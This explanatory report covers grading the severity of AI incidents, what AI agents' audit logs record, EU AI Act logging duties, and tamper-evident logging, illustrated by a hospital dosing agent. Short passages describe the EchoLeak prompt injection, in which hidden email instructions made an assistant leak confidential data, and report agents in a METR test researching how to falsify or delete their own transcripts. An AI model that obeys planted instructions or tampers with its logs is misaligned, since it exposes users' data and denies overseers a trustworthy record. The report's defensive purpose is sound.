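MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the entries in the AI Incident Database. It builds on a list of harm types from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity for a future version, and the tracker added levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker also added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation to the original ten categories, so MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13. An incident with no reported harm of a given type gets a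 1 for that type. The stopped dose therefore gets a 1 for physical harm, and the overdose would probably get a 2 or 3.

The scores are ordinal, which means they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats them this way, and Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Averages of these scores can therefore mislead. A year with 99 incidents at level 1 and one catastrophe at level 5 averages 1.04, while a year with 90 incidents at level 1 and 10 at level 2 averages 1.10, so the year with the catastrophe looks safer. Anyone who publishes averages should also give the number of incidents at each level.

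| Scale | Nurse stops the dose | Patient gets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | B | E |
| Aviation matrix | 3B | 4B |
| INES, by analogy | 2 | 3 |
| Numbered software levels, usual wording | 3 | 3 |
| Numbered software levels, with the patient-safety rule | 1 | 1 |
| MIT tracker, physical harm | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Older field in the AI Incident Database | Severe | Severe |

The database's older field gives both versions the same grade because the patient could have died in either. NCC MERP and the MIT tracker grade them differently because the patient was hurt in only one. A hospital could sensibly use NCC MERP for its statistics, and numbered levels with the patient-safety rule for its response. The aviation matrix is more useful later, when the hospital decides whether the tool may return to service.

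### Do graders agree?

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents, giving 100 ratings each. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is conventionally considered only "fair". On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements are penalised more than small ones.

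Two reviewers can agree most of the time and still have a kappa this low. For example, if each gives 90 ratings of 1 and 10 ratings of 4, and they differ on 12 of the 100 cases, they agree on 88%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so the kappa is 0.33. Of the 16 cases in which at least one reviewer saw serious harm, they agree on only four. Because most incidents cause no harm of most types, reviewers can agree on most ratings and still often disagree about which incidents caused serious harm.

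MIT then compared eight language models' grades with those the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity, several models matched or exceeded the agreement of 0.31 between the reviewers' initial grades. That agreement was low, and the comparison probably favoured the models, because a joint grade is likely to be less idiosyncratic than one reviewer's first attempt. MIT's claim that its classifier agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other is therefore true but modest.

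A model can also give different answers on repeated runs. Across five kinds of classification, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. MIT regards the study as a pilot and plans a larger one.

In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that the tracker's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by more in a few. These differences were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones. Commentary in the news reports had misled the model, so Mylius had it grade from a structured list of the reported harms instead. Hospitals could try the same with human graders, since an angry or apologetic account can sway people too.

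Models agree much better when the scale describes actions and they have a full record of those actions. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three models graded records of what AI agents had done, on a scale that started at L0 for harmless behaviour. Each model matched the reference grade in more than 85% of cases. But when a later step had made an attack worse, the correct grade was L6 and all three models always gave L4. Their grades reflected the worst single action but not the escalation. An operator who checked only whether the models agreed with each other would have missed this error.

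### Testing the criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of rules would pick out the AI incidents that need an international response. They drew up 27 candidate criteria from AI laws and from practice in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the grader?
2. Do existing rules exclude the area, as some do for military uses?
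3. Did an AI system help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others? If so, the grader assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
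6. Does containment require several countries?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries may share?

The immediate triggers follow the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues then applied the questions to ten incidents, asking what evidence was available at each stage. They also varied details, such as the number of countries, to see when the result would change.

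| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by state-backed hackers who used Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
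| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The rules worked well for sudden, severe events in which the AI system's role was clear, such as the espionage, but less well for harm that builds up gradually. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's written criteria. Gomez and colleagues escalated both because they judged the combined harm severe, so their judgement seems to have filled a gap in the scale.

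The test shows where the rules are unclear, but not how accurate they are, because the same team wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent list of correct answers. Two of the incidents also overlap because they draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently, and suggest exercises with a wider range of people.

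### Small harms that add up

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might be level 2 or 3, while the whole series reaches 4 or 5. A system that grades each complaint separately would never grade them above 3. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, deals with this by requiring firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

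Combining events does not help when the harm has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. If its existence alone triggered escalation, providers would be escalating constantly. They propose that providers measure the normal rate and escalate when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

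The approach makes sense, but it has a serious weakness. A provider whose product is already harmful would start with a high baseline, so its normal level of harm would never raise an alarm. Somebody other than the provider should therefore set a maximum as well. Many of the 500,000 users would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, so that figure is not a count of injuries caused by chatbots.

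Published statistics capture this kind of harm especially poorly. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents and is not meant to measure diffuse effects such as lost jobs. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built on news reports overrepresent sudden, dramatic events compared with slow ones.

### Violations of rights

Suppose a benefits office's model wrongly flags a family for fraud, and the family loses its income for three months. NCC MERP and INES have no category for this. Under the older field in the AI Incident Database, it would probably count as "moderate" if it materially affected the family's civil liberties, and "severe" if the same fault caused serious disruption across a region. The MIT tracker would rate financial loss, differential treatment and civil rights separately.

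Separate ratings are more informative, but they can understate overall severity because three ratings of 3 do not add up to a 4. Gomez and colleagues found this gap with the deepfakes. Graders also disagree most in these qualitative categories. An operator can reduce the disagreement by recording facts that people can check, such as how many decisions were wrong, how long each took to correct, and whether the family could appeal. Returning the money through back payments does not undo an eviction.

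Severity also depends on who is harmed. Gomez and colleagues want scales to account for vulnerability, because a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous for someone with psychosis. This seems right for the final grade, though the operator may know nothing about the user at first.

### Near misses and early grades

Security researchers got into the exposed Moltbook database in less than three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues graded the actual harm at 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. Break-ins by AI agents at the leading companies follow a similar pattern. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded at the end of November that none had clearly met the thresholds in US state laws, which depend largely on severe harm.

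Grades for potential harm are easy to inflate because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. Asking which safeguards remained, as Hong Kong's air accident investigators do, helps prevent this. When a nurse catches a mistaken 50 mg dose of morphine, the patient was closer to death if the nurse was the only remaining check than if a pharmacist and an infusion pump with a dose limit would also have caught the error.

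The first grade is often wrong, even when experts give it. In March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on INES. It raised the rating to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 after a month. With AI incidents, people may not know at first whether an AI system was involved. Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin plot partly because nobody had confirmed that AI played a role. An operator should keep such a case open, because most incidents are still unconfirmed on their first day.

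How cautious the first response should be depends on how the harm from a late response compares with the staff time wasted by an unnecessary one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unnecessary top-level response wastes 40 hours of staff time, and that a late response to a real emergency does damage the hospital would spend 2,000 hours to avoid. The top-level response is then worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 40 / 2,040, or about 2%. For a tool that doses patients, the threshold will usually be low.

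### A grading procedure

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA asked organisations that train or test advanced AI agents to set up severity scoring for control incidents and near misses. They named the agent's actions and the impact on internal or external systems as factors, but left a common score to future work. None appears to have followed by early December. NIST's November list of next steps on incident management did not mention one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force is designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to the government, which may need a shared scale. Until one exists, an operator has to write its own procedure. This one draws on the methods above:

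1. Record actual and potential harm separately, each as a range from the mildest to the worst grade that the facts allow. Note what is unknown.
2. Record how many people are affected, how many more could be, whether the event is still spreading, and what nobody can undo.
3. Set the response by the worst credible grade. Anyone may raise it, but only a named person may lower it, with a written reason.
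4. Look for events with the same cause, and grade the group as well as each case.
5. Grade again at fixed times and whenever an important fact changes. Keep the old grades, with the time and the grader's name.
6. When the inquiry ends, have someone who has not seen the earlier grades assign a final one for the statistics. Record any disagreement and how the graders resolved it.

Suppose the morphine error came from a software update that affected other patients too. The hospital's record might develop like this:

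| Time | What the hospital knows | Actual harm (NCC MERP) | Potential harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:05 | A nurse has stopped one dose, and the tool is still running | B to I, since other patients may have had overdoses | Death | Level 1: switch off the tool and look for other patients |
| Monday, 14:00 | The tool made 30 wrong recommendations, and six patients received the dose; all are alive | C to H | Death | Level 1: examine all six |
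| Thursday | Five patients were unharmed, and one recovered after an antidote | C to E | Death, if the tool returns unchanged | Level 3: keep the tool off and investigate |
| Final grade | A second grader confirms the findings | E for the group | Death | Closed |

The yearly statistics would then show one group of related incidents, with 30 wrong recommendations, six overdoses and one temporary injury.

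## What must be logged?

By Monday afternoon, the hospital in the morphine example knew that its tool had made 30 wrong recommendations and that six patients had received the dose, but only because the tool had recorded each recommendation. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) reports that customers who call Amazon's cloud incident team for help often have no logs of prompts and answers, no history of model versions and no traces of what their agents did. They can't collect this evidence after the incident.

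A good audit log has fields that let an investigator answer five basic questions: which version of the system acted, what input it received, what permissions it had, on whose authority it acted, and what effect it had.

### A sample log entry

Suppose the hospital's dosing tool is an agent that works with other agents. A doctor asks the main agent to prepare pain relief for a patient after surgery. The main agent passes the dose calculation to the dosing agent, which creates an order for 50 mg of morphine when the patient needs 5 mg. The log entry for that order might look like this:

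| Field | Value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48213 | Lets other entries refer to this one |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 10:02:14.318, UTC+1 | Puts events in order |
| Trace number | 7719 | Links all entries for the doctor's request |
| Parent entry | 48207, in which the main agent delegated the calculation | Shows where the task came from |
| System version | Dosing agent 4.2.1, with the versions of its model, instructions and code | Shows which release acted |
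| Input | Links to stored copies of the request, the patient's record and the dosing guideline | Shows what information the agent had |
| Agent identity | dosing-agent-03 | Separates the agent's actions from the doctor's |
| Permissions | May create orders, may not release drugs | Shows whether the agent stayed within its limits |
| Authority | Doctor 117, request at 10:01 | Shows who started the task |
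| Approval | None yet, a nurse must check the dose | Shows whether a person had reviewed the action |
| Action | Order tool 2.8: create order, morphine, 50 mg, injection | Shows exactly what the agent sent |
| Result | Accepted as order 90355 | Shows how the tool responded |
| State before and after | No morphine order before, one order for 50 mg after | Shows the immediate effect |

The entry does not include the final outcome, because at 10:02 nobody knows it. When the nurse stops the dose at 10:05, the system should write a new entry that refers to number 48213. If it changed the old entry instead, an investigator could no longer see what the system had recorded at 10:02.

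The version field needs several parts because an agent consists of a model, standing instructions and scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools), and an engineer can change any of these separately. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers log these changes for every new version. If the faulty release was 4.2.1, the hospital could find the other wrong recommendations by searching for every order from that release.

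Separate fields for the action and the result help to locate the fault. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents with agents, distinguishes between a tool malfunctioning, choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong values, and using tools in the wrong order. Here the agent sent "50 mg", so the value was wrong. If it had sent "5 mg" and the order tool had saved 50, the tool would be at fault. A log that contained only the saved order would not show which of these had happened.

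Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while it works through a task. A trace might show that the agent misread "5.0" as "50". The researchers acknowledge that a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. An investigator should therefore check it against the agent's inputs and actions.

Their evidence list covers activity logs, documentation of the system (with access to it where necessary), and information about the tools. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators. For example, a report would describe the order tool, give the exact system version, and include a redacted log. The company would keep the full log, the agent's exact requests to the tool, how the agent got access to it, and any errors.

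EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, illustrates the need for full logs. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe what could happen but omit the details that would show why the assistant complied. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the prompts passed between the assistant's components, and the outputs.

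### Agents that act for others

If the dosing agent used the doctor's login, the hospital's records would show that the doctor had ordered 50 mg. *Beyond Predictable Paths* therefore recommends knowing which identity an agent used for each tool call. This helps an investigator determine whether someone gave the agent the wrong access or the agent got around the access controls. The log must also include the agent's instructions, because identity and permissions can't fully explain an incident in which the agent stayed within its permissions and followed a dangerous instruction from a trusted user.

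AI systems tend to create many identities that do not belong to a person, such as service accounts, access keys and tokens. Saul reports that these are often missing from the inventories that incident teams use. He wants organisations to list each one with its permissions and normal behaviour, and to give it a human owner. Otherwise an investigator may find that "service-account-12" deleted a file but have nobody to ask about it.

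The trace number and the parent entry let an investigator rebuild a task as a tree, from the doctor's request through the main agent to each agent below it. The tree can still miss some influences. If one agent writes the wrong weight for a patient into a shared file, and another agent reads it an hour later for a different request, no parent entry links the two. The log should therefore also record which agents read and changed shared files.

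Tasks can also cross from one organisation to another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that both deployers and tool providers keep logs, because the deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's may better show what the tool did. Combining the logs can also help investigators follow sub-agents. The logs are much easier to combine if both contain the same trace number, so a hospital whose agent orders drugs from an outside pharmacy should send the number with each order. Without it, investigators would have to match entries by time, and they could confuse two orders if the organisations' clocks differ by a few seconds.

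### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Airliners carry two recorders. One stores measurements of the flight and the other stores the sound in the cockpit. Investigators use both, because the measurements show what the aircraft did and the conversation can show what the crew thought was happening. Road vehicles have simpler recorders:

| Recorder | What it stores | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|
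| Flight data recorder | Speed, altitude, control positions and many other measurements | The last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and other sounds in the cockpit | The last two hours on many aircraft, 25 on newer large ones |
| Event data recorder in cars | Speed, braking, seat belt use and the force of a crash | Typically five seconds before a crash and a moment after it |
| Recorder for automated driving, under UN Regulation 157 | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre | A note to the regulation equates 2,500 time-stamped entries with six months of use |

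An event data recorder can show that a car did not brake before a crash, but not necessarily whether a person or the software was driving. The recorder for automated driving shows who was driving and which software version the car had, but it records too little to explain why the software failed to brake. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule to extend the event data recorder's pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20, which would show more of what led up to a crash.

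In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight data recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot had caused an accident. Such a record is closer to what an AI investigation needs than a list of control changes. However, deciding which internal state is relevant is hard. A large language model computes billions of numbers for each piece of text it writes, so an operator would normally record its inputs, output text and actions instead.

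In aviation, Annex 13 restricts the disclosure of cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than investigation, partly because crews might otherwise speak less freely or resist the recorders. Chatbot conversation logs need similar limits, because patients or employees may tell a chatbot things they would not want a manager to read.

A recorder that overwrites old data works well for crashes because everyone notices them at once, but it can still erase the record of an obvious accident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off, and the crew landed safely. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the event. AI systems have this problem more often because weeks may pass before anyone notices a wrong risk rating.

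### The EU AI Act's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its daily operation.

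The article does not list the fields that most systems must log. It does so only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a police database. These systems must at least record:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
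- which people verified the result.

The third item covers only matches. If a camera fails to recognise a wanted person, the Act does not specifically require a record of the image. This protects the many passers-by who match nobody, but it will make false matches much easier for investigators to study than missed ones.

Article 19 requires each provider, and Article 26 each deployer, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Control will probably depend on where the dosing agent runs, with the hospital controlling most of the logs if it runs on the hospital's servers and the provider controlling most of them if it runs in the provider's cloud. The two should agree in advance who keeps which logs, because otherwise each may assume that the other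 has the evidence.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 for the eight listed areas and August 2028 for products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

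For AI in machinery, the Commission must add the requirements of Section 2 and Article 19 to the EU's separate machinery rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment. The guide does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over, so a factory that uses such machinery may not have the same duty to keep logs as a hospital that uses a dosing agent.

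### Two unfinished standards

Two draft standards give providers more detail than Article 12 does. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation for AI logging, and the European standard EN 18229-1 builds on it to show how a provider can meet the Act's requirements (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

In CEN and CENELEC's 2025 draft of the international standard *Artificial intelligence*, a log entry typically contains a time, a source, an event type, the recorded data and a severity level. The draft groups the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, so a user's request, signs of model drift and a manual intervention could each produce an entry. The provider must choose which events to log according to risk and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also document how accurate the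 timestamps are and what the system does when the log's memory is full.

The draft leaves providers a lot of freedom. For example, it recommends timestamps but does not strictly require them. It also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. But if an operator discovers a missing field during its first incident, it is too late to record that data for the incident. Operators would do better to stage a practice incident before launch and check whether their staff can answer the five questions from the log.

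The required information in VDE's summary is mostly about errors: error codes, severity, failed operations and attempts to recover. But a log that contains only errors would be especially weak, because a wrong dose may not trigger one. The operator therefore needs to log ordinary outputs too, which also provides the exposure figure for calculating incident rates.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets a stricter test for logs. An authority or the provider must be able to use them to reconstruct whether the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. For instance, if a nurse is supposed to confirm each dose within ten minutes, a missing confirmation can be worth logging. Providers must keep reassessing which events to log, since new risks may appear in use.

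Neither standard appears to be final as of early December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026, and the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed the European version as a final draft in mid-November. EN 18229-1 went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Compliance with the standard would create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act only after the Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

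The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have decided to save time on some AI standards by skipping the final vote if the comment stage goes well, leaving comments from that stage for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If they do this for EN 18229-1, its first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Storage, privacy and security

Text logs are usually cheap to store. Suppose a hospital group's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, each with 40 calls to a language model. If each call adds 1,500 tokens (pieces of text about four characters long), a task produces 60,000 tokens, or about 240 kilobytes. All the tasks together produce about 2.4 gigabytes a day.

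The model receives all the earlier text again with every call. If the operator stores the full input each time, the 40 inputs add up to 1.23 million tokens, or about 4.9 megabytes per task. Storing only the new text takes about a twentieth of the space. The table is based on an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte a month.

| What the operator stores | Per day | Six months | Ten years | Monthly cost with ten years of logs |
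|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 2.4 GB | 0.44 TB | 8.8 TB | $175 |
| Full input of every call | 49 GB | 9 TB | 180 TB | $3,600 |
| New text and a 200 KB screenshot for each call | 82 GB | 15 TB | 300 TB | $6,000 |

Backups and search tools could multiply these costs, but the total would still be modest for a hospital group. The operator can store only new text if it can still rebuild each full input exactly. If the scaffolding shortens old text to save space, the log must record what was removed.

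Video is much more expensive to store. A robotaxi with eight cameras that each produce five megabits per second generates 18 gigabytes an hour. A fleet of 1,000 such cars driving 16 hours a day would produce about 53,000 terabytes in six months, which would cost more than $1 million a month to store at the same price. A fleet operator therefore has a good reason to save full video only around unusual events and keep a simpler record of the rest.

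For text, privacy and security are stronger reasons to limit a log than cost. The dosing agent's inputs include patients' records, so a full log creates a second copy of sensitive data that thieves can steal. EU data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Logs can also contain passwords and access keys, which an attacker could use to break into other systems. An entry should identify the key an agent used without storing the key itself.

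Removing too much from a log can destroy evidence. In the EchoLeak case, an operator that deleted the text of all emails from its logs would also have deleted the hidden instructions that caused the leak. A better compromise is to keep two records. The first would contain the times, versions, permissions and actions, with a code in place of each patient's name. The second would contain the full inputs and outputs, and would have stricter access rules and be kept for a shorter time. The code limits what a thief or a curious employee can learn from the first record, but that record is not anonymous, because the hospital can still link it to a patient.

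### Why six months may be too short

Developers may delete logs much sooner than the Act's minimum. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data stored. A hospital that builds its agent on such a service would have to keep its own logs, because the developer may have none when an investigator asks for them.

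Even six months is short for many of these harms. Suppose a model misses a small tumour on a scan, and doctors find the cancer at the next screening two years later. The hospital will probably still have the scan and the written report. But if it deleted the logs after six months, it may not know which version of the model read the scan, what score it gave, or whether a radiologist overruled a correct warning. Agent logs can also be deleted too early. A six-month limit would have erased the record of Anthropic's January break-in before staff discovered it.

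Saul recommends checking that logs are kept for at least the organisation's mean time to detection. This is a useful minimum, but many incidents take longer than the mean to detect. If detection times are exponentially distributed, meaning that an undetected incident has the same chance of being discovered each day, 37% of incidents are detected after the mean. About 14% would go undetected for more than six months if the mean were three months, and 61% would if it were one year.

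The European draft standard would address this problem for hazards that could cause irreversible harm by requiring providers to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. For a model that reads scans, this could take years. Legal claims can also come late. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will generally have up to ten years from the date the product went on the market to bring a claim, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

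Keeping everything for 25 years would be hard to justify to the patients whose data it contains. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the company extends when an incident needs investigation, and longer periods from the start for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or financial decisions. For the dosing agent, the hospital could combine this with the two records:

| Record | Possible retention period |
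|---|---|
| Times, versions, permissions and actions | Ten years |
| Full inputs, outputs and reasoning traces | Two years |
| Screenshots | Six months |
| Everything linked to a suspected incident | Until the inquiry and any legal claims end |

At two kilobytes for each of the 400,000 model calls a day, the ten-year record would grow to about 2.9 terabytes and cost less than $60 a month to store. The hospital would still have to show that it needs the data for that long and find a way to erase a patient's details from a log designed to resist changes. The last row also depends on someone stopping the automatic deletion as soon as they suspect an incident, which nobody did in time on the Alaska Airlines flight.

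## How can a log show that it was not altered?

The log from the morphine case is useful to an investigator only if nobody has changed it since. An outside attacker may want to hide a break-in, an employee may want to hide a mistake, and the operator may expect a lawsuit. AI systems can also be a threat. METR (2026) found that agents in a security test had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts. Any of these could change, delete or reorder entries, or prevent an event from being logged.

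Preventing all tampering is probably impossible, because somebody has to administer the computer that holds the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore aimed to detect it, so that even an insider who controls the logging system could not change an old entry without leaving evidence.

### Chaining the entries together

The simplest defence is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

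*hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)*

The first entry uses a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this formula for the log of a gateway that approves or refuses AI agents' actions. The table applies the formula to four entries from the hospital, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 says "5 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
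| 1 | Doctor asks for pain relief | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Dosing agent orders 50 mg of morphine | 7c02 | e95b |
| 3 | Nurse stops the dose | 19d8 | 3b60 |
| 4 | Doctor orders 5 mg | c6e3 | 80af |

Suppose an employee changes "50 mg" in entry 2 to "5 mg". Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash now gets e95b, but the log contains 7c02. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, the check fails at entry 3, because that entry's hash, 19d8, was calculated using 7c02. Deleting entry 3, or swapping it with entry 4, also breaks the chain.

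The employee can escape detection by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards, which produces a valid chain that ends in 80af. This is quick even for a long log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype recorder for AI agents that needs about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per entry. At that speed, an insider could rewrite six months of the hospital group's log, about 73 million entries, in about an hour.

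The remedy is to store the latest hash somewhere the insider cannot change it. If the hospital sent c6e3 to its auditor at 10:30, the auditor can tell that a chain ending in 80af is not the one that existed then. Storing the hash elsewhere also protects the last entry, which has no later entry to reveal a change. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final entry.

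A lodged hash protects only the entries written before it. If the hospital lodges a hash once a day, an insider has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. Once an attacker has taken over the machine, nobody can rely on the new entries it writes, even if the hash chain is sound.

Digital signatures prevent anyone without the signing key from producing a false chain that passes verification. They do not stop the operator, who has the key, or an attacker who controls the machine that holds it.

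A chain can also fail verification when nobody has tampered with the log. If one program writes a dose as "5" and another exports it as "5.0", the two versions mean the same thing but have different hashes. The operator therefore has to set one exact format for entries before hashing them, including the order of the fields and how times and numbers are written.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

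Proving that one entry belongs to a hash chain takes a lot of data. If an investigator has the latest hash, the operator must still supply the chain from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach estimate this at 800 MB for a randomly chosen entry among 80 million, about the size of 40 million 20-byte hashes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes. With eight entries, H1 and H2 combine into H1–2, H1–2 and H3–4 combine into H1–4, and H1–4 and H5–8 combine into the root.

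To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. The investigator, who already has the root from a trusted source, does the rest:

| Step | The investigator hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 3 | H3 |
| 2 | H3 with H4 | H3–4 |
| 3 | H1–2 with H3–4 | H1–4 |
| 4 | H1–4 with H5–8 | The root |

If the result matches the trusted root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. This check, called an inclusion proof, does not require the investigator to read any other patient's entry.

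Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each) for a log of 10,000 agent actions. For 80 million entries, a proof containing only hashes needs 27 of them, or 864 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach reported proofs of about 3 KB for a log of that size, which is still far smaller than 800 MB. They used shorter hashes of 20 bytes, but their tree also stored 20 bytes of searchable attributes with each hash, such as the time and the program that produced the entry. Together, 27 hashes and their attributes take up 1,080 bytes. The proof also included the entry itself, which averaged about 175 bytes. Much of the rest may have come from an inefficient file format, since ordinary compression halved the size of the proofs.

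Investigators also need to know that the log has only grown since they last saw it. The operator can show this with a consistency proof. Suppose an auditor kept the root, H1–4, from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies H5–8, and the auditor hashes H1–4 and H5–8 together. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

The proof is longer when the old log does not fill exactly half of the tree. To connect a three-entry log with the eight-entry one, the operator would supply H3, H4, H1–2 and H5–8. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give a formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by which a consistency proof for 80 million entries needs at most 28 hashes. Their specification covers public logs of the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, but they note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

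### Checkpoints, timestamps and witnesses

An administrator can rebuild a Merkle tree just as easily as a hash chain. Zhang's system, for example, does not defend against someone with full control of the computer. The operator therefore publishes checkpoints at regular intervals. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's name, number of entries and root. Anyone who has kept an old checkpoint can demand a consistency proof between it and the newest one.

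A trusted timestamp shows that a checkpoint existed by a given time. An outside authority receives the root's hash, adds the time and signs both. An operator who invents an entry next month cannot get it timestamped with today's date. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that such evidence sets only a latest possible time for the entry. The recorded event may have happened much earlier.

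Timestamps do not stop an operator from keeping two logs. The hospital could show its regulator a log with an order for 50 mg and its insurer one with an order for 5 mg. Both could have valid signatures, valid proofs and genuine timestamps. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could defeat their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

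Independent witnesses make it much harder to alter a log undetected. Mih (2026), in a draft internet specification, defines a witness as a party other than the log's operator that checks whether each new checkpoint is consistent with the earlier ones it received. The witness typically signs the new checkpoint only if the consistency proof is valid. It needs only the checkpoints and the proofs, so it never sees patient data.

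Suppose the regulator and the insurer each accept a checkpoint only if two of the same three named witnesses have signed it. To get conflicting logs accepted, the hospital would need at least one witness to sign both, which only a dishonest or careless witness would do.

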